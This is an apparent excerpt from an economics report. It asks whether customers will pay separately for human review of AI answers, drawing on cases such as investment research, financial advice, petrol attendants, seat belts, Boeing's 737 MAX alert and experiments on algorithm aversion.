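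Governments have since tried to undo the split. In 2021 the EU again let managers combine payments for trading and research, but only for research on companies worth up to €1 billion. The decline in research did not slow, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026). Since June 2026 EU rules have allowed joint payment for research on companies of any size, if managers assess its quality every year and tell clients how they pay. Britain made a similar change for individually managed portfolios in 2024 and for funds in 2025. The FCA, the British regulator, said in *Investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025) that it was "less certain" that the payment rules had caused the decline.

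Few managers have gone back to charging clients for research. In July 2025, 87% of respondents to a survey by Substantive Research, which sells data on research spending, predicted that clients would be funding at least half of all research budgets within two years (*Buy Side Survey Confirms That UK/EU Regulators Were Right To Soften MiFID*, 2025). By April 2026, only a few small European firms had switched, according to the company's *New Survey Shows US Investment Research Budgets Recover Post-MiFID II* (2026). Managers worry about how clients will react. In a poll for S&P Global's *Joint Payments and the Future of Research Funding* (2026), 57% named client acceptance as the biggest remaining challenge, though the percentages suggest that only about 35 people answered.

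An AI company that removes human review from its standard price could have the same trouble putting it back. Customers used to paying $1 for an answer will see $11 as a price rise, even if $11 was the normal price three years earlier.

The gain in accuracy is less likely to carry over to medical review. Fund managers can compare each forecast with the profits the company later reports, but patients have nothing similar. Regular buyers of translation are more like fund managers, so separate pricing might well drive out the linguists who miss the most errors.

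### Financial advice after Britain banned commissions

Insurers and fund companies used to pay British financial advisers a commission for selling their products. Advice seemed free to customers, but the commission came out of their investments. The Retail Distribution Review reforms, which mostly took effect at the end of 2012, banned these commissions on new investment advice. They also required advisers to agree a fee with each client and to hold higher qualifications.

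Commissions had made large investors subsidise small ones. Suppose advising a client takes £1,200 of an adviser's time and the commission is 3%. A client with £200,000 brings in £6,000, while one with £10,000 brings in £300. Once clients see the fee, the larger one may refuse to pay £6,000 for £1,200 of work, and the smaller one won't pay £1,200 for advice on £10,000. Many advisers still charge a percentage but turn away small accounts, as hybrid investment services do by setting minimum balances.

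The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 when the ban began, and banks made some of the deepest cuts. Some who left were near retirement and didn't want to sit new exams, so the visible fee explains only part of the fall. Numbers later began to recover. Financial Reporter's *Progress in adviser market moving at a 'glacial pace' following FCA reviews* gives the regulator's estimate that 4.1 million adults (8%) had taken advice in 2020, up from 3.1 million (6%) in 2017. By 2024 the share was about 9%.

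All three figures come from after the ban, so they can't show whether fewer people took advice because of it. Another cause of the rise was that in 2015 the government let people over 55 withdraw their pension savings as they liked, which gave many of them a large financial decision to make and a reason to pay for help.

Critics of the ban warned of an "advice gap", in which people who would benefit from advice can't get it at a price they are willing to pay. Investment Week reported that the regulator's first review of the reforms found little evidence of a gap, though the regulator had some concerns about the cost of advice. As with investment research, the service that remained seems to have improved. The review also found that advisers had become less biased towards particular products, presumably because they no longer earned more from some products than from others.

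The regulator was less satisfied by 2020, when its evaluation found that advisers' services and prices clustered around certain points and that this affected how many people sought advice, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA notes significant price clustering*. A saver with a simple question may need half an hour of an adviser's time but find only firms that sell a full financial plan. Britain's latest reform, "targeted support", took effect in April 2026 and is meant to fill this gap. It lets a firm suggest a course of action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, without the expense of a personal recommendation for each one.

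Financial advice resembles AI review more than these other cases do in one respect, because its customers are ordinary people who can't easily judge what they have bought. But a $39 tax review costs a small fraction of the price of a financial plan, and AI services already sell half an hour of human help, which British advisers didn't. Price should therefore exclude fewer people from AI review than it did from financial advice.

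### Petrol stations, with and without a legal mandate

Petrol-station attendants once filled the tank, and many also checked the oil and tyres. The price of the petrol included this service. Self-service spread across most of the United States in the 1970s, at first alongside attended pumps where drivers paid more per gallon. Full service is now rare, and most of the stations that still offer it are in New Jersey, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026).

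New Jersey has banned self-service gas since 1949. The ban followed a price war in which a small station let drivers fill their own tanks and charged less than its larger competitors. The larger stations asked the state for a ban, citing safety and jobs. The safety concern may have been justified, since pumps were more dangerous then. Oregon passed its own ban in 1951.

Every driver in the two states therefore used an attendant, whether or not they wanted one. In 2018 Oregon allowed self-service in its least populated counties, which made it possible to estimate what the attendants cost. The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas* reports that the price of petrol there fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, and that an earlier study had put the cost of such bans at 3 to 5 cents. A fall of 4.4 cents saves 53 cents on a 12-gallon tank. The Cato Institute's *Self-Service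 Bans and Gasoline Prices* argues that the saving could be larger in New Jersey, where wages are higher.

In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey drivers preferred to have someone else pump their petrol. But in a Monmouth University poll, 70% said they would rather do it themselves if that made petrol 15 cents a gallon cheaper, or $1.80 a tank, according to *How much do you save by pumping your own gas?*. If both polls are right, many people who like having an attendant wouldn't pay that much for one. Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether they would pay 53 cents a tank.

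Attendants cost only 53 cents a tank because every driver has to use them. An attendant who earns $16 an hour must fill about 30 tanks an hour to cover his pay. If the station also sold self-service petrol and only a tenth of those drivers still wanted the attendant, he would fill three tanks an hour and each would have to bring in $5.33. Some of those three drivers would then switch to self-service. Full service could disappear this way even though most drivers would have paid 53 cents to keep it. Keeping a doctor waiting for patients costs much more than keeping a petrol attendant.

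Oregon has since compromised with a 2023 law that allows self-service across the state. A station can't have more self-service pumps than attended ones and must charge the same price at both, according to News 12 New Jersey's *New Oregon law leaves New Jersey as final state*. The equal price protects attendants from the price competition that eliminated their jobs elsewhere. It also means that drivers' use of attended pumps in Oregon shows only that they like the service when it costs nothing extra.

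The attendant's check of the oil and tyres resembles human review more than the pumping does. Drivers could easily pump their own petrol in two minutes, and they had to or they would run out. They could also check their own tyres, but nothing happened that day if they didn't. More reliable cars and dashboard warning lights have replaced part of this check, much as a more accurate AI could replace part of a reviewer's work.

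### Checked baggage

U.S. airlines traditionally included two checked bags in the ticket price. *A-La-Carte Pricing in the Airline Industry* describes how several of them began charging for both in 2008. Passengers complained, but airlines kept checking bags even though no law required it, and they collected more than $7 billion in baggage fees in 2024.

Brueckner, Lee and colleagues found in *Product Unbundling in the Travel Industry* that when airlines introduced checked-bag fees, fares fell by less than the fees, so the total price of a trip rose for passengers who checked a bag. For example, if an airline introduces a $25 fee and lowers its average fare by $5, a passenger who doesn't check a bag saves $5, while one who does pays $20 more. Airlines also responded to competitors' fees by lowering their own fares by about 2% on average.

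In the example of the 1,000 buyers, splitting an $11 service into a $1 answer and a $10 review did not raise the total price for customers who bought both. The airlines' experience suggests that separate pricing could raise it. An AI company might charge $3 for the answer and $12 for the review. Human review would survive, but the customers who value it most would pay $15 for both instead of $11.

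Southwest Airlines let passengers check two bags free for 17 years after its rivals began charging, and advertised this heavily. A company can evidently include a service that its competitors charge for, at least when customers notice the difference as soon as they pay. In May 2025, however, Southwest also began charging most passengers $35 for the first bag.

### What separates survival from decline

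Checked baggage has some advantages that the other services lack. Passengers can't postpone it until after the trip, and they know within an hour of landing whether the airline has done its job. They can manage with a carry-on bag for a weekend but not for three weeks.

| Service | Can customers postpone it? | Can they see its value? | Cheap substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked baggage | No | Yes | A carry-on, for short trips | Survived as a paid extra |
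| Investment research | Often | Partly, once companies report profits | In-house analysts, for large firms | Shrank and became more accurate |
| Financial advice | Often for years | Rarely | Buying funds online | Shrank, then partly recovered |
| Petrol attendants | No | Yes | Two minutes of the driver's time | Nearly vanished without a mandate |

A good substitute can be enough to end a service. Drivers could see what the attendant did and needed it every week, but they still stopped paying for it once they could do it themselves. Financial advice had no substitute of the same quality, but people could put off paying for it without immediate harm. This pattern is plausible but untested, since there are only four cases and regulators started two of them.

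By these standards, a visit to one of Doctronic's doctors for antibiotics should survive separate pricing about as well as checked baggage did. The patient needs the drug today, sees the prescription and can't write it herself. A doctor's review of what an AI said about a cholesterol reading is more like financial advice. The patient can wait, and if the doctor agrees with the AI, she gets little tangible for her $29.

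A tax customer has to decide whether to buy an expert review before she files, and that deadline helps sell the review. But she may notice no difference if she files without one, whereas a traveller would notice being without a suitcase.

The cheapest substitute for a human reviewer may be a different AI model, which costs a few cents and gives a second opinion in seconds. It will catch some mistakes, but probably fewer of the ones both models make because they learned from similar data. Many customers won't know the difference between human and AI review, so they may choose the AI even when it is worse.

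Investment research is already moving this way. Substantive Research reported in *Benchmarking Analyst Quality In An AI-Driven Research Market* (2026) that 70% of large fund managers expect AI to write the routine updates on companies, while they increasingly reserve their payments for access to the best analysts. They expect to pay to talk with an expert whose judgment they trust, which is a different service from having someone check the AI's routine work. Brokers have been keeping their senior analysts and junior assistants but reducing the number of mid-level analysts, 736 of whom left between 2023 and 2026. Those analysts would have been the obvious replacements for today's senior ones.

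## Do people pay for safety when it is optional?

A patient who pays $29 for a doctor to check an AI's answer is mostly buying protection against a rare but serious mistake. Economists have long studied what people pay to reduce other risks, especially in cars, and those studies are a better guide to how people value such protection than the examples of petrol attendants and baggage fees.

Researchers measure how much people will pay for safety in two ways. Surveys ask people whether they would pay, say, $50 more for a safer car. A survey can cover products that don't exist yet, but nobody has to spend the money, and people often give similar answers for a small risk and one ten times as large. Studies of actual choices look at how much more drivers pay for safer cars, or how much more employers must pay workers to do dangerous jobs. These choices involve real money, but the researcher has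 to guess how large people thought the risk was.

Suppose a buyer pays $50 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Dividing $50 by that risk gives $5 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The figure means that 100,000 buyers like her would together pay $5 million to prevent an average of one death among them. It doesn't imply that she would accept $5 million to die.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets a higher figure, now $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, removing the 1-in-100,000 risk is worth $142. A $29 doctor's review would be worth buying if it lowered the patient's risk of death by 1 in 490,000, even if it had no other benefit.

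### Seat belts and Ford's safety campaign

Carmakers sold seat belts as an option for years before the law required them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US transport department, reports that the carmaker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

Ford made a much bigger effort with its 1956 models. The cars came standard with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash. Optional padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16, or $25 with seat belts. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for promoting safety. The table compares how many buyers chose these options with how many chose other new Ford options in their first year.

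| Option | First year | Share of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11% to 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Seat belts sold better in their first year than power steering had. Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to orders of about 50 a month, and couldn't meet the demand.

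Still, at least 86% of buyers declined the belts. Ford believed that belts in every vehicle would halve the 40,000 annual deaths on American roads. With about 65 million vehicles in use, that would have saved one life over ten years for every 325 vehicles. Ronan says a front pair cost about $30 installed, so belts would have cost less than $10,000 per life saved, or less than $100,000 if Ford's estimate was ten times too high.

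Few of the people who declined seat belts can have placed so little value on their lives. Many thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, although researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of serious injury. Others feared that a belt would trap them in a fire or under water, which happened in about one injury accident in 200. People can therefore refuse to pay for safety because they are mistaken about the product. Similarly, a patient may decline a useful review by a doctor because they think the doctor will only repeat the AI's answer.

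Effort also put people off, since a driver has to fasten a seat belt on every trip, while padding works without her doing anything. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) reported that fewer than 20% of people in cars wore seat belts, more than a decade after the law made them standard equipment. The rest had already paid for the belts but didn't take the two seconds to fasten them. Human review should sell better if the customer doesn't have to send in a word count and wait for a quote.

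Ford dropped safety as an advertising theme in early 1956, after Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, and many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* still links that slogan to the campaign's failure to increase sales. But Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% that year, compared with 26.6% for the whole industry, and its market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet had also restyled its cars, while Ford's looked much the same as the year before. Ronan argues that safety did sell, and *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from the car-history site Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away.

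Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they expected. About that many buyers (14% of 1.47 million) named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford, but many of them might have bought one anyway. The campaign probably neither raised nor lowered total sales by much.

Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars, wrote that General Motors executives had pressed Ford to stop advertising safety because talk of crashes made people less keen on driving. AI companies have a similar reason not to advertise that a doctor checks their AI's work, since doing so reminds customers that the AI makes mistakes.

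### Air bags and crash ratings

General Motors planned to build a million cars with air bags for 1974 and 1975, but it built only about 10,000 before giving up in 1976. The company blamed weak demand, though its officials later admitted that it had promoted the air bags poorly. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing*, which draws on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, concludes that sellers first had to calm buyers' fears and doubts.

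By the early 1990s many car buyers wanted air bags. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that people became willing to pay more for them as they heard about real experiences from friends and the media. Federal rules already required new cars to have either air bags or automatic seat belts, which probably helped put air bags in enough cars for these stories to spread. Stories about a doctor catching an AI's mistake will spread more slowly, because patients may not want to discuss their symptoms.

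Buying safety equipment doesn't always make people safer. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get air bags and antilock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster. Similarly, a shopkeeper who pays a linguist to check a contract may stop reading it carefully herself.

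Crash ratings let buyers choose a safer car instead of adding safety equipment to one they had already picked. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, began rating cars in 1995 and gives the best a "Top Safety Pick" award. The institute changes the requirements in most years, so a model can gain or lose the award even if its crash results stay the same. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses these changes and Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019 to estimate that an award raises demand for a model by about 11%. Part of that increase may come from dealers advertising the award.

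Dealers have also reported higher sales after good ratings, but their reports are less convincing. For *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, Cicchino (2013) surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after a new test of small SUVs. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, sales of the Subaru Forester, which did well, rose 14%, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which did badly, fell 2%. But sales of all Subarus rose 11%, so the Forester's rating may explain only a small part of its increase.

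*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) simulated what would happen if car buyers saw an exact safety score instead of a few broad grades. In the simulation, buyers chose different cars and deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. A label such as "doctor-reviewed" is coarser than those grades, because a service either has it or doesn't. Once most services have the label, it does little to help buyers choose between them. Government crash ratings had this problem by 2005, when *Vehicle Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that scores had risen so far that they hardly differed between cars.

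Higher scores also meant safer cars, including for buyers who never looked at a rating. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate that carmakers' improvements in response to IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The institute was evaluating its own program. The researchers allow for some federal safety rules but otherwise credit the tests with the whole increase in the share of cars rated good, including improvements that carmakers would have made anyway. If the tests caused only a quarter of the improvement, they still saved about 12,000 lives.

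### Boeing's optional indicator

Airlines understand safety equipment far better than car buyers do, yet most declined an optional indicator on Boeing's 737 MAX. It showed the plane's angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wings lose lift. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, fewer than 20% of the MAX planes delivered before the first crash had the indicator.

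A separate warning, the disagree alert, was supposed to be standard on every MAX. It would light up when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, a sign that one of them had probably failed. Boeing first told its software supplier, Collins, to tie the alert to the optional indicator, then reversed that instruction in November 2014.

In 2015 Boeing found that the alert could appear even when a sensor was giving no valid data. Collins fixed this by making the software show the alert only when the indicator was on the screen. As a result, the alert could never appear on planes without the indicator. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing this.

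Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It put off the fix until a software update planned for 2020 and didn't tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A year later, it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that still described a working alert. By the time a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, about 200 planes had alerts that didn't work. Ethiopian Airlines, which lost a MAX the following March, hadn't bought the indicator either. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, faulty sensor data led MCAS, an automatic system, to push the plane's nose down.

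Boeing and the FAA maintain that the alert wasn't necessary for safe flight. Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left Lion Air's pilots less aware of what was happening. The faulty sensor was already 21 degrees off on the plane's previous flight, so a warning then might have led mechanics to it before the plane took off again.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing moved up its schedule for the fix. The FAA approved the new software in February 2019, but Boeing delivered only one plane with it before the FAA grounded the MAX in March. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required a working alert on every plane and a redesigned MCAS that compares readings from both sensors. DeFazio and Larsen, two leaders of the House committee, later asked the transport department's inspector general to review why the FAA hadn't taken action against Boeing over the alert.

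The two airlines turned down an optional indicator, believing they had the alert, so the case is weak evidence that airlines won't pay for safety. It does show that making one feature optional can disable another. An AI health company that moves its doctors into a paid tier could make a similar mistake if free users' emergencies go to the same doctors. It would need to test whether a free user with chest pain still reaches a person.

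### Paying for privacy and security

Digital products are closer to AI services, and researchers have used real purchases to test what people will pay for privacy. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai et al., 2011), participants bought batteries and a sex toy online with their own credit cards. When search results showed how well each shop protected privacy, participants paid about 60 cents more for a product costing about $15 to buy from a shop with a better rating. Without the ratings, they tended to choose the cheapest shop. That premium is only about 4% of the price, whereas a $10 review of a $1 answer costs ten times as much as the answer.

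How much people will pay for privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that nobody could trace to them or a $12 card that recorded their purchases under their names, then offered to swap it for the other. Of those who started with the $10 card, 52% kept it, but only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for privacy.

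An AI service could therefore sell far more reviews by including them in an $11 price and offering $10 off to anyone who declines. The prices would be the same as for a $1 answer with an optional $10 review, but if only one company did this, it would lose customers who compare headline prices.

Security labels can also persuade people to pay. In an experiment with 180 people, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023, *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*) gave participants a financial reason to state honestly what they would pay for internet-connected devices. Participants would pay significantly more for better privacy and security. They would pay the most for cloud storage that didn't identify them and the least for a second login step after the password, mainly because it was inconvenient. As with seat belts, people valued protection less when it required effort.

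### Which risks people pay to avoid

People tend to ignore a small risk if they consider it one occasion at a time. In 1978 Paul Slovic and colleagues told some people the tiny chance of dying on a single car trip, and others the chance of death or disabling injury over a lifetime of driving. About 10% of the first group said they would wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of the second. The study measured intentions rather than purchases, but AI companies could also present risk over a longer period. If an AI makes a serious mistake in one answer in 1,000, someone who asks 200 questions a year has an 18% chance of getting at least one such answer. Seeing that figure might persuade her to buy a yearly membership, though it doesn't make a review of any single answer more valuable.

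Car buyers pay for their own safety much more readily than for other people's. Duong and Scott estimate that when two cars collide, an extra 1,000 pounds of weight in one raises the risk of a death in the other by about 31%. Buyers still have a reason to choose heavier cars, which better protect the people inside. Crash ratings leave out this advantage, and Duong and Scott calculate that including it would push buyers towards heavier cars and cause up to $215 million in additional harm to others. Similarly, a label that tells a patient about her own risk could persuade her to pay for human review, but a label warning that mistranslated heater instructions could burn customers would probably persuade few shops to hire a linguist.

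Buyers also have little reason to pay for safety if they assume that every product on sale is already safe. In 1956 Consumers Union found that 26 of the 39 brands of seat belt it tested failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. A driver who trusted the carmaker wouldn't have looked for a stronger belt. People may trust a free medical AI from a company like Amazon in the same way. That trust may be justified if the AI is accurate, but it gives the company less reason to offer a doctor's review of its answers.

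## Do people prefer a human enough to pay for one?

Someone can like the idea of a doctor checking an AI's answer but still refuse to pay $29 for it. People may feel more comfortable with a doctor involved, choose the checked answer when both cost the same, or pay extra for it. Only those who pay extra sustain a doctor-checked option, and researchers have rarely measured how many people would.

Experiments on attitudes to algorithms have mostly measured how closely people follow free advice. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 29 publications whose 84 experiments all used free advice.

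### Experiments before 2025

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. The term comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They then chose whether the bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Neither option cost anything, so price did not affect the choice.

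Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) that this held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much. If people want a human partly for a sense of control, a company can provide that sense without hiring anyone by letting customers edit answers, which costs almost nothing.

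Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated such things as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimates. They relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

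The results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, while most of Logg's hadn't seen any. Users of a medical or tax AI are probably more like Logg's participants, since they rarely learn that an answer was wrong.

The preference for a human also depends on the task. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for objective ones. They were more willing to use an algorithm when the task was presented as more objective. People should therefore want a human less for a tax return than for a conversation about a failing marriage, even if the AI is equally good at both.

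Medicine is an exception to this pattern, since people want a human even for a diagnosis. In experiments published in 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as about equally accurate. In a separate study, the most that participants said they would pay was lower for automated care than for care from a human. This is direct evidence of a premium for a human, although the participants didn't actually have to pay.

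Longoni and colleagues traced this resistance to a fear that a machine would overlook what was unusual about the patient. The resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, and also when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. A human reviewer therefore removes the objection, but an AI that seems to know the patient may also remove it. Counsel's free AI already reads the customer's medical records, which could reduce demand for its $29 doctor.

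A 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with about 82,000 reactions to AI and human decisions. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer the human. If this is right, better AI will weaken the preference for human review only in services where customers see no need for a tailored decision.

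Most of these experiments used statistical formulas or imaginary machines, and many took place before ordinary people could discuss a diagnosis with a chatbot. They explain why people want a human, but they don't reliably show how many want one now.

### Bank customers who followed the banker

The best field evidence comes from one of Germany's largest savings banks. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained an AI on about a million personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. They asked 27 of the bank's advisers to assess loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. The advisers had the final say, which changed the advice but did not make it significantly more or less accurate.

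In autumn 2021 the researchers approached customers at two branches and gave each of them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers made each decision once without advice and again after receiving it. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Twenty customers, chosen by lottery, received the real proceeds of one decision, which averaged €107.65.

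The 42 customers who heard about a banker working with the AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than the 45 who heard only about the AI. The banker had changed some of the advice, which makes that comparison harder to interpret, but on the four loans where the AI and the banker agreed completely, customers still followed the banker's advice more often (79% of the time, compared with 68% for the AI's). The banker's involvement made the most difference for riskier loans, at 21 points. The 9-point difference for safer loans could have been chance.

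Customers didn't seem to think the banker improved the advice. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker, and followed it about as often. If customers had valued combining a banker's judgment with an AI's calculations, the third group should have followed the advice less often.

Yang and colleagues tested this further in a 2024 online experiment, analyzing data from 87 people. Everyone received identical advice and was told that it was right about 70% of the time. The banker's involvement still raised the share of advice people followed by 7 percentage points, about half the effect at the bank. Yet participants expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time and the AI to be right close to 70% of the time. A plausible explanation, though not a certain one with only 87 participants, is that the banker added emotional trust, a feeling of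 comfort with the adviser, especially among people who were unsure of their own decisions.

This result is a reason to doubt that customers will insist on careful review. The bankers spent about a minute on each of ten loans. Customers weren't told how long the bankers had spent, but the banker's presence still reassured them, so a company could offer the same reassurance with a ten-second review.

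Customers' payoffs were an estimated 45% higher with the banker's advice, mostly because they followed good advice on risky loans. The estimate uses logarithms, so avoiding a near-total loss counts for much more than earning a slightly better return. If the advice had been bad, the banker's involvement would have led more customers to make a mistake.

The bank's customers didn't pay for advice or choose their adviser. Yang and colleagues suggest that customers who follow advice more might eventually pay more for it, but they didn't test this. People who still visit a branch may also like dealing with bankers more than app users do.

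### When a human label adds nothing

Other experiments with investment advice have found no such benefit. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) describes an experiment in which everyone read the same research report, but it was attributed to either a human, an AI that explained its reasoning, an AI that didn't, or an AI under human supervision. Readers found the human-supervised version the least credible, although the differences were small, and the labels had no effect on how they invested.

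In a second experiment, readers trusted a report mainly when they inferred that someone competent had checked it before they saw it, which suggests why a label can fail. Customers can't tell from "human-supervised AI" who checked the work or whether that person was any good, while the German customers heard about a banker, whose job they understood. Counsel is closer to the German bank because it puts a doctor into the conversation. Customers may place little value on a promise of "human oversight" at the bottom of a page, so a company that pays for real review could waste its money by describing it that way.

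An AI can also be more persuasive than a human. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose online between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive to persuade, also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

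At the German bank, customers received nearly the same written advice whoever it was attributed to, but in the fund experiment, the chatbot and the humans made their own arguments. People may well give more weight to a human than to an AI that says the same thing, yet follow the AI when it offers more arguments. If a consumer service sells human review, its free AI may be so persuasive that customers see no reason to ask a doctor.

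### What people offered with their own money

In the first experiment by Hanaki and colleagues, 311 students at the University of Osaka forecast share prices from charts and earned up to 20 points per forecast for accuracy. They could then buy a second forecast to help them revise their own. It came from an algorithm, professional analysts or other students, depending on the group.

Each student named the most she would pay for the advice, from 0 to 10 points. For each chart, a computer then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than her maximum, she received the advice and paid the drawn price rather than her maximum. Naming less than the advice was worth to her couldn't lower the price and could make her miss advice she wanted, so she had a reason to answer honestly.

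| Source of advice | Average maximum price | Highest price at which advice paid off on average |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 points | 0 |
| Professional analysts | 4.21 points | 1.94 points |
| Other students | 3.02 points | 1.11 points |

The students offered three-quarters of a point more for the algorithm's advice than for the analysts', though a gap of this size could arise by chance about one time in ten. The analysts' advice was worth about two points more, so the students overpaid for the algorithm by far more than for the analysts. The stakes were small, since a point was worth 6 yen, or about 4 US cents.

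A second experiment, in February 2026, gave 201 students detailed feedback after each of 20 forecasts and raised the value of a point to 60 yen. This time the students offered similar amounts for advice from the algorithm and from human experts. But once they had bought the advice, they relied more on the experts, moving their forecasts more than 70% of the way towards the experts' and about 60% of the way towards the algorithm's.

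In the first experiment, students who offered more for advice didn't follow it more closely once they had it. So the German customers' preference for a banker's advice may be very weak evidence of whether they would have paid a fee for the banker.

Each student in Osaka was offered only one source of advice, so none of them chose between a human and an algorithm. The analysts' advice was an average of 198 people's forecasts, which doesn't offer the comfort of talking to a banker. The experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically pay a premium for human expertise, but weaker evidence about whether patients would pay more for a doctor who talks to them.

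Hanaki and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2023 study by Holzmeister and colleagues, in which clients could hand over investment decisions to an expert or an algorithm. The clients preferred the algorithm, but those willing to hand over their decisions would pay about the same for either.

### Saying they would pay more, and paying the same

People often overstate what they would pay for a human. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the rest knew it was by an AI. Everyone then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. A random draw like the one in Osaka gave them a reason to answer honestly.

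Readers who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But they offered about 18 cents for the ending, within a fifth of a cent of what other readers offered, and were willing to work almost exactly as long.

Afterwards, 37% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing, and fewer than 2% said the same of AI writing. The people who said they valued human writing more marked the AI's version down by even more than the average reader did, but they still offered just as much money for its ending.

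The experiment gives good reason to discount what people say in surveys about paying for a human, but its results may not carry over to medical advice. Someone halfway through a story wants to know what happens, whoever wrote it. Participants also made their offers in private, whereas some people buy handmade goods partly to be seen buying them. That motive would add little demand for human tiers, though, because few people would show off a doctor's review of their cholesterol reading. The experiment also couldn't rule out a small effect on payment.

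Products other than stories give a similar result. In *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?*, Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with three products, ranging from functional to highly creative. Telling people that a human had made the product had no effect for the functional one or the highly creative one. A translated contract is a functional product, and its buyer probably cares whether the deadlines are right rather than who typed them, so a company has to sell a linguist's review as a way to make the translation more accurate.

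### Job seekers and the value of a human decision

People value human involvement highly when no price is attached. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which of each pair they would rather have judge their application. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what an applicant could do about a rejection.

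| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that applicants choose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
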